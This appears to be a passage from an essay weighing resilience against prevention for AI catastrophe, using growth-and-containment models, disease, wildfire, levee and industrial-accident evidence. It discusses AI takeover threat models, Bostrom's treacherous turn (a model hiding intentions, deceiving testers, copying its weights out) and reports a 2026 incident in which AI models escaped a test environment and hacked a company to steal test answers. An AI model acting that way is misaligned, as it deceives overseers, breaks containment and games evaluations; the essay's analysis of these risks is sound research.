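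Taleb and colleagues call something fragile if the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock. A fall from ten metres, for example, injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. If damage grows with the square of the shock, one shock of size 10 does 100 units of damage, while ten separate shocks of size 1 do 10 units in total. Keeping shocks small and separate therefore reduces the damage, whatever causes them. Taleb and colleagues endorse two policies against ruin, and one is to build barriers that stop shocks from spreading. Network segmentation is such a barrier, so their advice does not rely on prevention alone for the most extreme harms.

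They do distrust measures that add something new to a system, because the side effects may create the danger the measures were meant to prevent. They would rather remove the source of the threat. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that regulating AI in a complex system rearranges risks as well as reducing them. By this standard, separating two networks is safer than protecting both with the same AI system. A ban on superintelligence also removes a threat, although enforcing it worldwide would require many new measures with their own side effects.

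Barth and Schreft similarly conclude that because regulators can't prevent a banking crisis that nobody has imagined, they should make the financial system able to withstand one. Barth and Schreft recommend rules that adapt to change, apply to everyone and cover the system as a whole. Their examples are buffers, backstops and automatic stabilisers, which take effect in a crisis without a new decision. They expect private firms to invest too little in these safeguards, because markets can't price an unimagined event and because one firm's weakness lowers the value of everyone else's preparations.

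They also describe a "cliff", a breaking point beyond which a system is too damaged to function. General preparation is useful only if the unforeseen event doesn't push the system past that point and acts through a weakness that the preparation covers. In 1998 the HIV drug ritonavir began to form a new kind of crystal that the body can't absorb, according to Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?*, an essay in favour of halting AI development. Each new crystal seeded others, and staff probably carried traces from a plant in Chicago to one in Italy, until neither plant could make the original form. Although the change was unforeseen, the manufacturer still had ample means to recover, and it brought out a reformulated capsule after several years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

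Mirror life is a harder case. These hypothetical microbes would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life, so immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria might not recognise them. Air filters should still catch them, because they trap particles by size. But filters in buildings would not protect crops or wild animals.

Torchbearer Community mainly worries that a superintelligence would search for weaknesses that people have never noticed. If a society has 1,000 weaknesses and has covered 990 of them, a random accident hits an uncovered one 1% of the time. An attacker who tries 100 different weaknesses at random has about a 65% chance of finding an uncovered one. If the society covers 999, the attacker's chance falls to 10%, but a superintelligence that could identify the last weakness would need only one attempt. General preparation therefore helps most against accidents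 and ordinary attackers.

The possibility of surprise can also be a reason for prevention. Not building a superintelligence prevents every attack it could make, including those nobody has thought of. This works because the source of the danger is known, even though the method is not. By contrast, the next pandemic could come from an animal, a state or a lone attacker, but it will probably spread in one of a few familiar ways, so general preparation has the advantage over prevention.

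### Black swans in AI law

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) brought these ideas into AI law. Kolt found that American and European proposals concentrated on immediate harms to individuals and did too little about three other problems: general-purpose models, whose flaws can carry over into everything built on them; the spread of AI to malicious users; and damage to social and political institutions. Kolt uses "black swan" loosely. One example is an attack through the AI systems that control aviation, on the scale of 11 September or worse, that sets off a geopolitical conflict. By Barth and Schreft's definition this is a grey swan, because Kolt can describe it in advance.

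Under Kolt's five principles of "algorithmic preparedness", regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, combine strategies that don't fail together, choose rules that still work as AI systems multiply, keep testing new approaches, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Combining three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time reduces the chance that all three fail to one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but leaves it at one in ten if they always fail from the same cause. To test new approaches, a regulator could pay members of the public to find flaws in high-risk systems, then plant some flaws and see whether anyone reports them.

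Most of Kolt's concrete proposals are preventive, despite the word "preparedness". They include monitoring what new models can do, making chip makers and cloud companies vet their customers, and limiting access to the most advanced systems.

Kolt nevertheless rejects strict precaution, because going without a technology means losing its benefits and because restrictions can backfire, as some pandemic lockdowns did when they reduced access to health care. Kolt prefers the maximin principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has explored in detail. Under maximin, regulators choose the policy with the least bad worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. But if extinction is possible under every policy, every worst case is the same, and maximin is no more useful for choosing between policies than infinite costs are. Giving worst cases more weight in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis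 avoids this problem, though Kolt does not specify how much more.

The EU's final AI Act covers systemic risk from general-purpose models, but Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, criticise its definition of that risk, which is limited to actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Read literally, this definition excludes black swans.

Kolt and colleagues also argue for precaution without assuming infinite harm. When harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies it, while the burden of early restrictions often grows only in proportion to how long they last. If the number of infected computers doubles every day, waiting ten days makes the problem about a thousand times as large, whereas ten days of restrictions may be only ten times as burdensome as one. Regulators should therefore be ready to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results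 from red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour. The case for drastic action can even weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the harm may have spread too far for the action to work.

Restrictions can also cause harm that multiplies, for example if they delay a vaccine during an epidemic. Still, for harms that spread quickly, the fact that they multiply is a sounder basis for precaution than the claim that they are infinite, and it favours resilience as much as prevention. Kolt and colleagues' main comparison is with lockdowns and border closures, which governments impose after an outbreak has begun and which work best while it is still small.

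## Whether catastrophes grow from small incidents that can be contained

In arguing for early action, Kolt and colleagues assume that harm starts small and multiplies. If most catastrophes begin that way, premise 3 is doubtful, because a quarantine or software patch that stops a small incident also stops the disaster it would have become. But some catastrophes may start large or grow unnoticed. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can spread from an untended campfire in a dry forest or set a wide area alight almost at once after a failure at an industrial plant.

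### A model of growth and stopping

Suppose that an incident starts with one unit of harm and grows exponentially at rate g, so that after time t it has reached e^(gt). Suppose also that somebody contains it at a random moment, with the same chance s per unit of time however long it has been growing. The probability that it is still growing after time t is then e^(−st). To exceed x times its starting size, it has to escape containment for a time of ln(x)/g, and the probability of that is

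P(harm > x) = e^(−s ln(x)/g) = x^(−s/g).

This is the Pareto formula with a tail exponent of s/g. Taleb's explanation of heavy tails in epidemics uses the same arithmetic, but here the exponent is a ratio of two speeds that a society can try to change. Either faster containment or slower growth raises the exponent.

If harm doubles every week, g is about 0.69 per week. If containment takes a week on average, s is 1 and the exponent is 1.44. About one incident in 28 then grows tenfold, and one in 21,000 grows a thousandfold. Cutting the average containment time to half a week doubles the exponent, which squares each of these probabilities, so one incident in 770 grows tenfold and one in 450 million grows a thousandfold. The average final size only falls from 3.3 units to 1.5, so an official who tracked the average would miss nearly all of the improvement in the tail.

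The benefit increases with the size of the harm, which is the reverse of premise 3. But only the ratio of growth speed to containment speed matters, so faster growth can cancel the benefit. If AI made harm double twice a week while containment still took a week, the exponent would fall to 0.72 and one incident in 146 would grow a thousandfold. Defenders would have to halve their response time to restore the original exponent.

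### When the assumptions fail

These results may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that people notice the growth from the beginning, that a large incident is no harder to stop than a small one, and that all incidents are alike. The table shows the chance of thousandfold growth when each assumption is dropped in turn.

| Case | Containment takes a week | Containment takes half a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
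| All assumptions hold | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 450 million |
| Nobody notices until harm has grown a hundredfold | 1 in 28 | 1 in 770 |
| Nobody can stop it once harm has grown a hundredfold | 1 in 770 | 1 in 590,000 |
| One incident in 10,000 can't be stopped at any size | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 10,000 |

When growth is hidden at first, responders start only once harm has reached a hundred units, and it needs to grow just tenfold more to reach a thousand. Working twice as fast still makes reaching a thousand 28 times less likely, which is useful but far less than the original 21,000 times. If nobody notices until harm has grown a thousandfold, response time has no effect on the chance of it growing that much.

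In the third case, an incident that passes a hundred units keeps growing until it runs out of things to damage. The results would be dragon-kings, which don't fit the curve for smaller incidents. But each starts as a small incident that can be stopped, so faster containment still makes them 770 times rarer. Faster containment achieves little only in the last case, where it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about a third. That case includes the separate source of catastrophe from the earlier mixture, which sets a minimum probability that work on ordinary incidents can't reduce.

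So the critics have to show that some catastrophes never pass through a stage in which somebody could have seen and stopped them. Showing that catastrophes behave differently from small incidents isn't enough.

The second assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. Governments commit far more people and money to a large emergency than to a small one. If that makes large incidents easier to stop, the tail is thinner than the formula implies.

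### Outbreaks of disease

Epidemiologists often model the start of an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average of R. The figures here assume that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when infections happen independently. With R at exactly 1, about one introduced case in 40 leads to at least 1,000 cases. With R at 0.9, only about one in 100,000 does, although the share of first cases who infect nobody rises only from 37% to 41%. With R at 1.1, 18% of introduced cases start outbreaks that keep growing until people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect. A modest measure can therefore make large outbreaks much rarer if it moves R from just above 1 to just below it. Against a disease with an R of 3, the same measure would slow the epidemic but not stop it.

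Real diseases spread less evenly than this. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, found that most people with SARS infected few others or none, while a small minority infected many. With an R of 3 and their estimate of the unevenness, about 76% of introductions die out on their own, compared with 6% under a Poisson distribution. The remaining outbreaks are more explosive. Uneven spread helps containment, because closing the places where superspreading happens prevents a large share of infections. It also makes a record without large outbreaks misleading. Five introductions in a row would all die out without intervention about 25% of the time, and a government could easily credit its own policies.

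Containing a small incident depends as much on whether its growth is visible as on how fast it grows. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) showed that the success of isolation and contact tracing depends heavily on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. People with SARS mostly became infectious after they fell ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, and the 2003 outbreak ended after roughly 8,000 known cases. Influenza spreads earlier in the illness and is much harder to stop this way. COVID-19 also spread before symptoms, and it became a pandemic. An engineered virus could spread before or after symptoms appear, and an attacker who understood the difference would choose one that spreads before.

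### The accident triangle

Safety managers have argued about the same question for decades. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Managers drew this as a triangle with major injuries at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

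The ratio doesn't imply that, because any collection of events in which small ones outnumber large ones makes a triangle, even if the two are as unrelated as paper cuts and boiler explosions. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's main critics, has pointed to American workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 fell by 34%, while those above $50,000 fell by only 7%. These data are observational, and medical costs may explain part of the gap, but premise 3 predicts this pattern.

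The best-known failure of the triangle is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had been recording low rates of personal injury, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that managers' reliance on those rates had hidden the state of the plant. Falls from ladders and overfilled towers have different causes, so years of success in preventing falls had not made the tower any less likely to overfill.

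But the explosion had small precursors. The Board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and most start-ups of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. BP could have used these events as warnings, and they were different in kind from the injuries it was counting. For AI, this suggests that we can learn very little about the risk of engineered pandemics from a fall in fraud losses, but a good deal from a dangerous DNA order that slipped past a supplier's screening.

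Nuclear accidents show the remaining possibility. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*) found that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the distribution of costs also developed an extremely heavy tail, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6, and the two costliest accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. They also found signs of a runaway regime, in which the worst accidents are even larger than this tail predicts. Chernobyl's reactor ran out of control within seconds, too fast for its operators to contain. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the cooling of several reactors at once, so there was no small accident to contain, although a higher sea wall or better-placed generators, both resilience measures, might have prevented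 the disaster.

### Decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes

AI researchers disagree about which of these patterns an AI catastrophe would follow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a misaligned superintelligence, drives humanity extinct or permanently cripples it. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

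Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Forgeries have ruined public debate, hackers get in through household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what is happening, protests become riots, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without this earlier damage might have survived the same cyberattack.

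In terms of the growth model, each disruption in this story lowers s, the rate at which society contains the next one. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains how that might happen. A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of its parts. Bales describes four ways in which harms from AI could reduce a society's ability to respond to others:

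- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so lose interest in solving the problem.
- Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problem is.

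Incidents that happen at the same time can compete for the same responders. Suppose that a country's responders can contain one incident in a week on average, and that two incidents begin together, each doubling in size every week. If the responders divide their effort equally, each incident takes two weeks on average to contain, and its chance of growing a thousandfold rises from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 146. Preventing either incident would therefore make the other 146 times less likely to grow that much. The critics' premises leave out this way that work on moderate harms can affect the risk of catastrophe, even when the moderate harm could never have become a catastrophe itself.

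Neither philosopher offers evidence about how likely this is. Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and sets aside ways AI might strengthen a society's defences. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can travel quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

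Early containment would also interrupt only some of the paths that Bales describes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe, a term he uses for permanent dystopia as well as extinction. In one path, a few people, companies or states gain AI's benefits and powers of surveillance, and use them to gain still more. In another, organisations hand over decisions to AI systems to avoid losing to competitors that do the same, until no human is effectively in charge. Either could happen through legal and profitable steps, without any incident that people would call an emergency, so there would be nothing to patch or quarantine. Competition law or limits on what AI systems may decide would be more relevant.

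The third path is a takeover by misaligned AI in a society that a polycrisis has already weakened. Bales thinks takeover is more plausible in that setting for two reasons. AI systems might already control much of the economy and the military, so they would need less skill to seize the rest, and people would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. Resilience therefore matters even in the critics' main scenario, though how much depends on how capable the AI is. A system only slightly more capable than a healthy society might fail if that society's institutions still work, while a far more capable system would succeed whether or not they do.

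Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that events move slowly enough for people to keep up, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. Those conditions give containment time to work, but Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway doesn't assume them. A superintelligence that acquires computing power becomes better at acquiring more, and nothing limits it the way a shortage of prey limits predators that overhunt. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends centralised control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative ones.

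### Whether every path passes a checkpoint

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence could not act without warning, because any path to extinction passes several natural checkpoints at which people could notice the danger and step in. The paper starts from the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, and changing its environment.

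AI doesn't currently compete with humans for resources, because humans supply everything it runs on. To do without them, an AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, along with the supply chains connecting them. Richards and colleagues expect automation on that scale to take a long time, with each major step as a checkpoint. An AI also can't hunt people unless it controls weapons of mass destruction, and governments would first have to build autonomous versions of those weapons. On environmental harm, they note that people have to build the data centres.

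They consider the objection that a superintelligence could persuade people to do these things for it. Their answer is to invest in defences against manipulation by today's AI systems, much as companies train staff and buy software to stop phishing. This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that a defence against ordinary scams would also work against a far more skilled manipulator, which contradicts premise 3.

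A checkpoint also helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there. Companies want automated factories and more data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so most steps on this path would look like economic progress. Richards and colleagues partly rely on robotics advancing much more slowly than software, which could change. A takeover could also happen before full automation. An AI that controlled the economy could keep the people it needed and dispense with them later, when humans would no longer control the checkpoints.

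Even if the argument is right, it supports acting on a warning to prevent harm, for example by refusing to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction or by halting a data centre. It doesn't follow that society could absorb the harm if everybody ignored the warning.

The opposing view is that a capable misaligned system may cause a catastrophe without first causing a smaller incident of the same kind. An AI that tried to seize a little power and failed would probably be retrained or deleted. If it understood this, it would have a reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the growth model, such a catastrophe belongs in the last row of the table, because people would see no harm until there was more than they could contain.

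This is a serious problem for anybody waiting for small takeovers, but there might still be some warning. A system has to be quite capable to judge when an attempt would succeed, so less capable ones might try too early. Useful precursors might also be more like the high liquid levels at Texas City than the injuries there. A model might deceive its testers or copy its weights out of secure storage without hurting anybody. The rules in California and the EU already require developers to report some behaviour of this kind, but it is uncertain whether the reports would come in time. If there are several different misaligned systems, it is more likely that at least one will reveal itself early, but copies of a single model might all stay hidden.

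### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency gives some idea of how well containment works when AI speeds up both attack and defense. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Many people in cybersecurity expected a wave of mass hacking. Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026), who had expected it too, reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that it had not come.

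The containment was fast only after researchers reported a working attack. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a repair and repeatedly stalled, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure". On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw. The repair then became the top priority, and developers eventually worked on it around the clock.

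The Foundation published the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after the report. Large web hosts had received them earlier, in confidence, so that much of the internet would be safe before attackers learned the details. Identifiers for the two flaws began circulating online the day before the release, but by then most of the work was complete.

Some attackers started even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October and reported mass activity soon after the release. Most of this activity seems to have failed. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October and confirmed two successes, both by one attacker against decoy servers that GreyNoise had left vulnerable on purpose. But decoys mainly catch attackers who try every server they can find, and a skilled group with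 a particular target would have little reason to touch one. Also on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported attacks in four countries that had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government.

PHP's developers also had to correct their earlier fixes. On 19 November they fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the original route. Containment in this case looks more like a series of partial successes, with many servers still unpatched, than the single moment in the growth model.

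How much harm the fixes prevented is unclear. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Whittaker thinks the confidential disclosure worked but also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, the same leak might have ended very differently. The case does show that defenders are not bound to lose once AI can find flaws in old software, since AI-assisted researchers reported the flaws and gave defenders a ten-week start.

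The incident is much weaker evidence about the rare ones that grow very large. In the growth model, only one in 21,000 incidents grows a thousandfold or more even at the slower speed of containment, so one incident that stayed small can't show whether a society needs a week or half a week to contain an incident. The attackers were also human, and they used a flaw that defenders already knew about. A better test would compare how quickly defenders patched each of hundreds of flaws with how many servers attackers took over through it, paying most attention to the few attacks that spread furthest.

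## Whether success against small harms makes large ones worse

Quick containment keeps most incidents small, but it might also make the rare large ones worse. This charge goes further than premise 3, which only denies that resilience does much about extreme harm. It could be true for three different reasons:

- **Stored-up danger:** Small harms may use up something that large ones need, as small fires burn the dead wood that would feed a big one.
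- **Riskier behaviour:** People who feel protected may put more at stake, for example by building homes behind a levee, an embankment that holds back a river. Economists call this moral hazard when somebody else bears part of the loss.
- **Lost warnings:** Small disasters may frighten governments into preventing large ones, and a society that copes well may never get the fright.

A statistical effect is easily mistaken for any of these. A defence that works best against small harms leaves a higher proportion of large ones among those that remain. On the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.5, eliminating every event below 10 units raises the average event size from 3 to 30 without adding any large events.

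### Wildfires

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated millions of forest fires, running each one several times with the same weather and fuel and changing only the firefighting. Under maximum suppression, crews arrived within an hour and put out nearly all but the most intense fires. The largest 1% of fires then accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. On average, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. But the total area burned was smaller than without suppression.

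Most of this is the statistical effect. The simulation treats each fire as independent of earlier ones, so putting out a fire today doesn't leave more fuel for the next. Kreider and colleagues distinguish this "suppression bias" from the better-known "suppression paradox", in which unburned fuel builds up.

They tested the effect of extra fuel separately. Under maximum suppression, burned area grew by 3.7% for each year's worth of added fuel. Suppose suppression initially cuts burned area by 90%, and fuel stays constant in forests where fires burn freely. Growth at that rate would cancel the benefit after about 63 years. Accumulated danger can therefore take decades to outweigh the gains, and people who judge a programme by its first ten years would miss it.

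Other simulations differ on how much suppression affects large fires. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* models a Mediterranean landscape, where strong active suppression cut burned area by up to about 89%. Large fires' share of the burned area also fell, from 82–85% without suppression, the opposite of what Kreider and colleagues found. But *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* supports the fuel mechanism. When firefighters let more fires burn in mild years, the burned patches gave them more chances to stop fires in dangerous years.

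Kreider and colleagues also tested a policy that left mild fires alone and concentrated on more intense ones, which reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 15–17% compared with no suppression. So the outcome depends on which harms a defence removes. A defence that absorbs the first part of every loss resembles maximum suppression, while one that slows an epidemic's growth reduces the largest outbreaks most.

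### Building behind levees

In 1964, engineers built levees around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved into the protected area. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* cites this as one case of a pattern researchers have found in many places, in which flood protection goes together with more people and property in the path of floods. The geographer Gilbert White identified the problem in the 1940s, according to *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on people and water. The review also describes how New Orleans raised its levees over many decades to protect a growing city, until a rare flood caused a catastrophe.

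A levee can make the worst floods more harmful and still reduce the average harm. Suppose that 1,000 people live where a river floods once in ten years. A levee stops every flood except the once-in-a-century one, and the population behind it grows to 4,000. The expected number of people flooded falls from 100 a year to 40, but the worst flood now reaches four times as many people. The average rises only if the population grows more than tenfold. For AI, if most of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes, a much smaller increase in exposure could raise the average harm.

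The growth is hard to blame entirely on levees, because towns near rivers also grow for other reasons and governments tend to protect places that are already growing. Some of the effect also comes from law. Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explained in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the standards of the national flood insurance programme, building rules for floodplains no longer apply behind it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) argues that the official flood zone boundary has a similar effect, by encouraging building in and near places that flood. A government could keep both the levee and the building rules, which would preserve most of the protection while adding less new risk.

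### Whether AI developers would take more risk

The equivalent worry about AI is that developers would release more dangerous systems if society became better at coping with the results. Even a small response could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose that resilience halves moderate harms and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2%, and that developers respond by taking 3% more risk of every kind. Moderate harms still fall by nearly half, but catastrophe becomes about 1% more likely, since 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.01. If resilience had also halved the probability of catastrophe, developers would have to double their risk-taking to cancel the benefit. So moral hazard is most dangerous where premise 3 is true.

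Nobody seems to have measured whether developers respond this way, and the models make conflicting predictions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster and race forever only if that risk is low enough. Resilience could therefore encourage a race by making disaster less likely. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the race intensifies as the existential threat grows, so lowering the threat should make the race less intense.

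*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers a closer parallel to levees. It models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that bind only the second company can make the product less safe, whereas suitable standards for both make it safer. The model shows how responsibility can shift downstream, but it covers only regulated businesses that bargain over revenue, so it is not evidence that air filters or vaccine stockpiles would have the same effect.

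Competition may drive developers' risk-taking more than societal resilience does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even at the highest level of private risk, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If developers already take nearly all the risk that competition pushes them to take, better hospitals and backups will not lead them to take much more.

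### Whether small disasters prompt prevention

If governments learn to prevent large disasters by experiencing small ones, resilience to small disasters could leave them less prepared for large ones. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for this kind of learning in 85 countries by comparing the frequency and severity of natural disasters in 2007–2011 with changes in each country's disaster risk reduction policies over the next four years. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

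Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their 30-year averages. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale, while Japan's did not change, even after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident. The countries scored themselves, and the data don't show whether better policies made anyone safer. The hazards in the study are also familiar ones, and governments might learn more from a first AI disaster than from another flood, because fewer of them have already made up their minds about AI.

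There was something like a warning about AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, members of Congress from both parties had a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026). Other senators had different proposals, including a ban on superintelligence. But Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three bills, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections.

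The incident therefore changed the debate faster than it changed the law. It also didn't obviously slow OpenAI down. A week after the disclosure, its chief executive was in Washington to push for a speedy release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A later OpenAI technical report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of tests. That failure was due to inattention rather than to resilience.

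*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason to expect little from warnings alone. A limited disaster may convince every developer that the danger is greater, but each still gains by arriving first. If each also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the disaster could speed up the race. In this model, a warning helps only if it leads to measures that change developers' payoffs, such as liability for damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists what makes warnings lead to effective change as an open question.

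### A Climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, turn the worry about enlarging the tail into a general argument against AI safety measures. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. The argument for AI has four premises:

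1. **Certain failure:** AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. **Common decency:** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

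It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must decide which premise to give up. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

They consider three kinds of reply. *Optimism* is the view that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. *Mitigation* is the view that AI will fail but we can try to soften the fall, as a net under the climber would. That makes it the reply closest to resilience. *Holism* is the view that we should also consider everything that happens after the first failure. People might learn from a serious failure, AI's benefits might outweigh its harms, or catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case preventing smaller disasters is still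 worthwhile.

Cappelen and colleagues answer mainly by pointing to three obstacles. *Bottlenecking* means that every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. The *perfection barrier* means that safety needs ever finer control, while random destruction needs none. They think this is worse for mitigation than for prevention, because damage is much harder to undo than to cause, like the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. *Equilibrium fluctuation* means that even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it does.

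Mitigation might also make the timing of failure more variable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The arithmetic is right, but the argument doesn't show that mitigation would spread out failures in this way.

The focus on the *first* failure is a more serious weakness. If vaccines reduce an outbreak's toll from 12,000 deaths to 8,000, the outbreak no longer counts as a failure by their definition. The first failure that does count then comes later and is probably larger, although the vaccines saved 4,000 people and may have made nothing worse.

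An AI failure may not end AI development the way a climber's first fall ends the climb. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each equally likely to fail, and that only the third is powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. The table shows the chance of that catastrophe.

| Chance that each generation fails | Catastrophe if the first failure ends development | Catastrophe if development continues regardless |
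| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 33% | 14.8% | 33% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 10% |

If the first failure ends development, making each generation safer can raise the risk of catastrophe, because development is less likely to stop early. Large enough improvements still lower that risk. If development continues regardless of failures, every improvement lowers the risk. If a failure ends development half the time, lowering each generation's chance of failure from 50% to 20% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 28% to 16%. The argument therefore depends on early failures being effective warnings, and neither the study of natural disasters nor the Hugging Face incident provides much evidence that they are.

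There may also be a limit to how bad a failure can get. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would then apply only up to the point where a failure might kill everyone, though they suggest that AI could do something worse. If extinction is the worst outcome, delaying a failure that would already cause it gives people more years of life without making the failure any worse.

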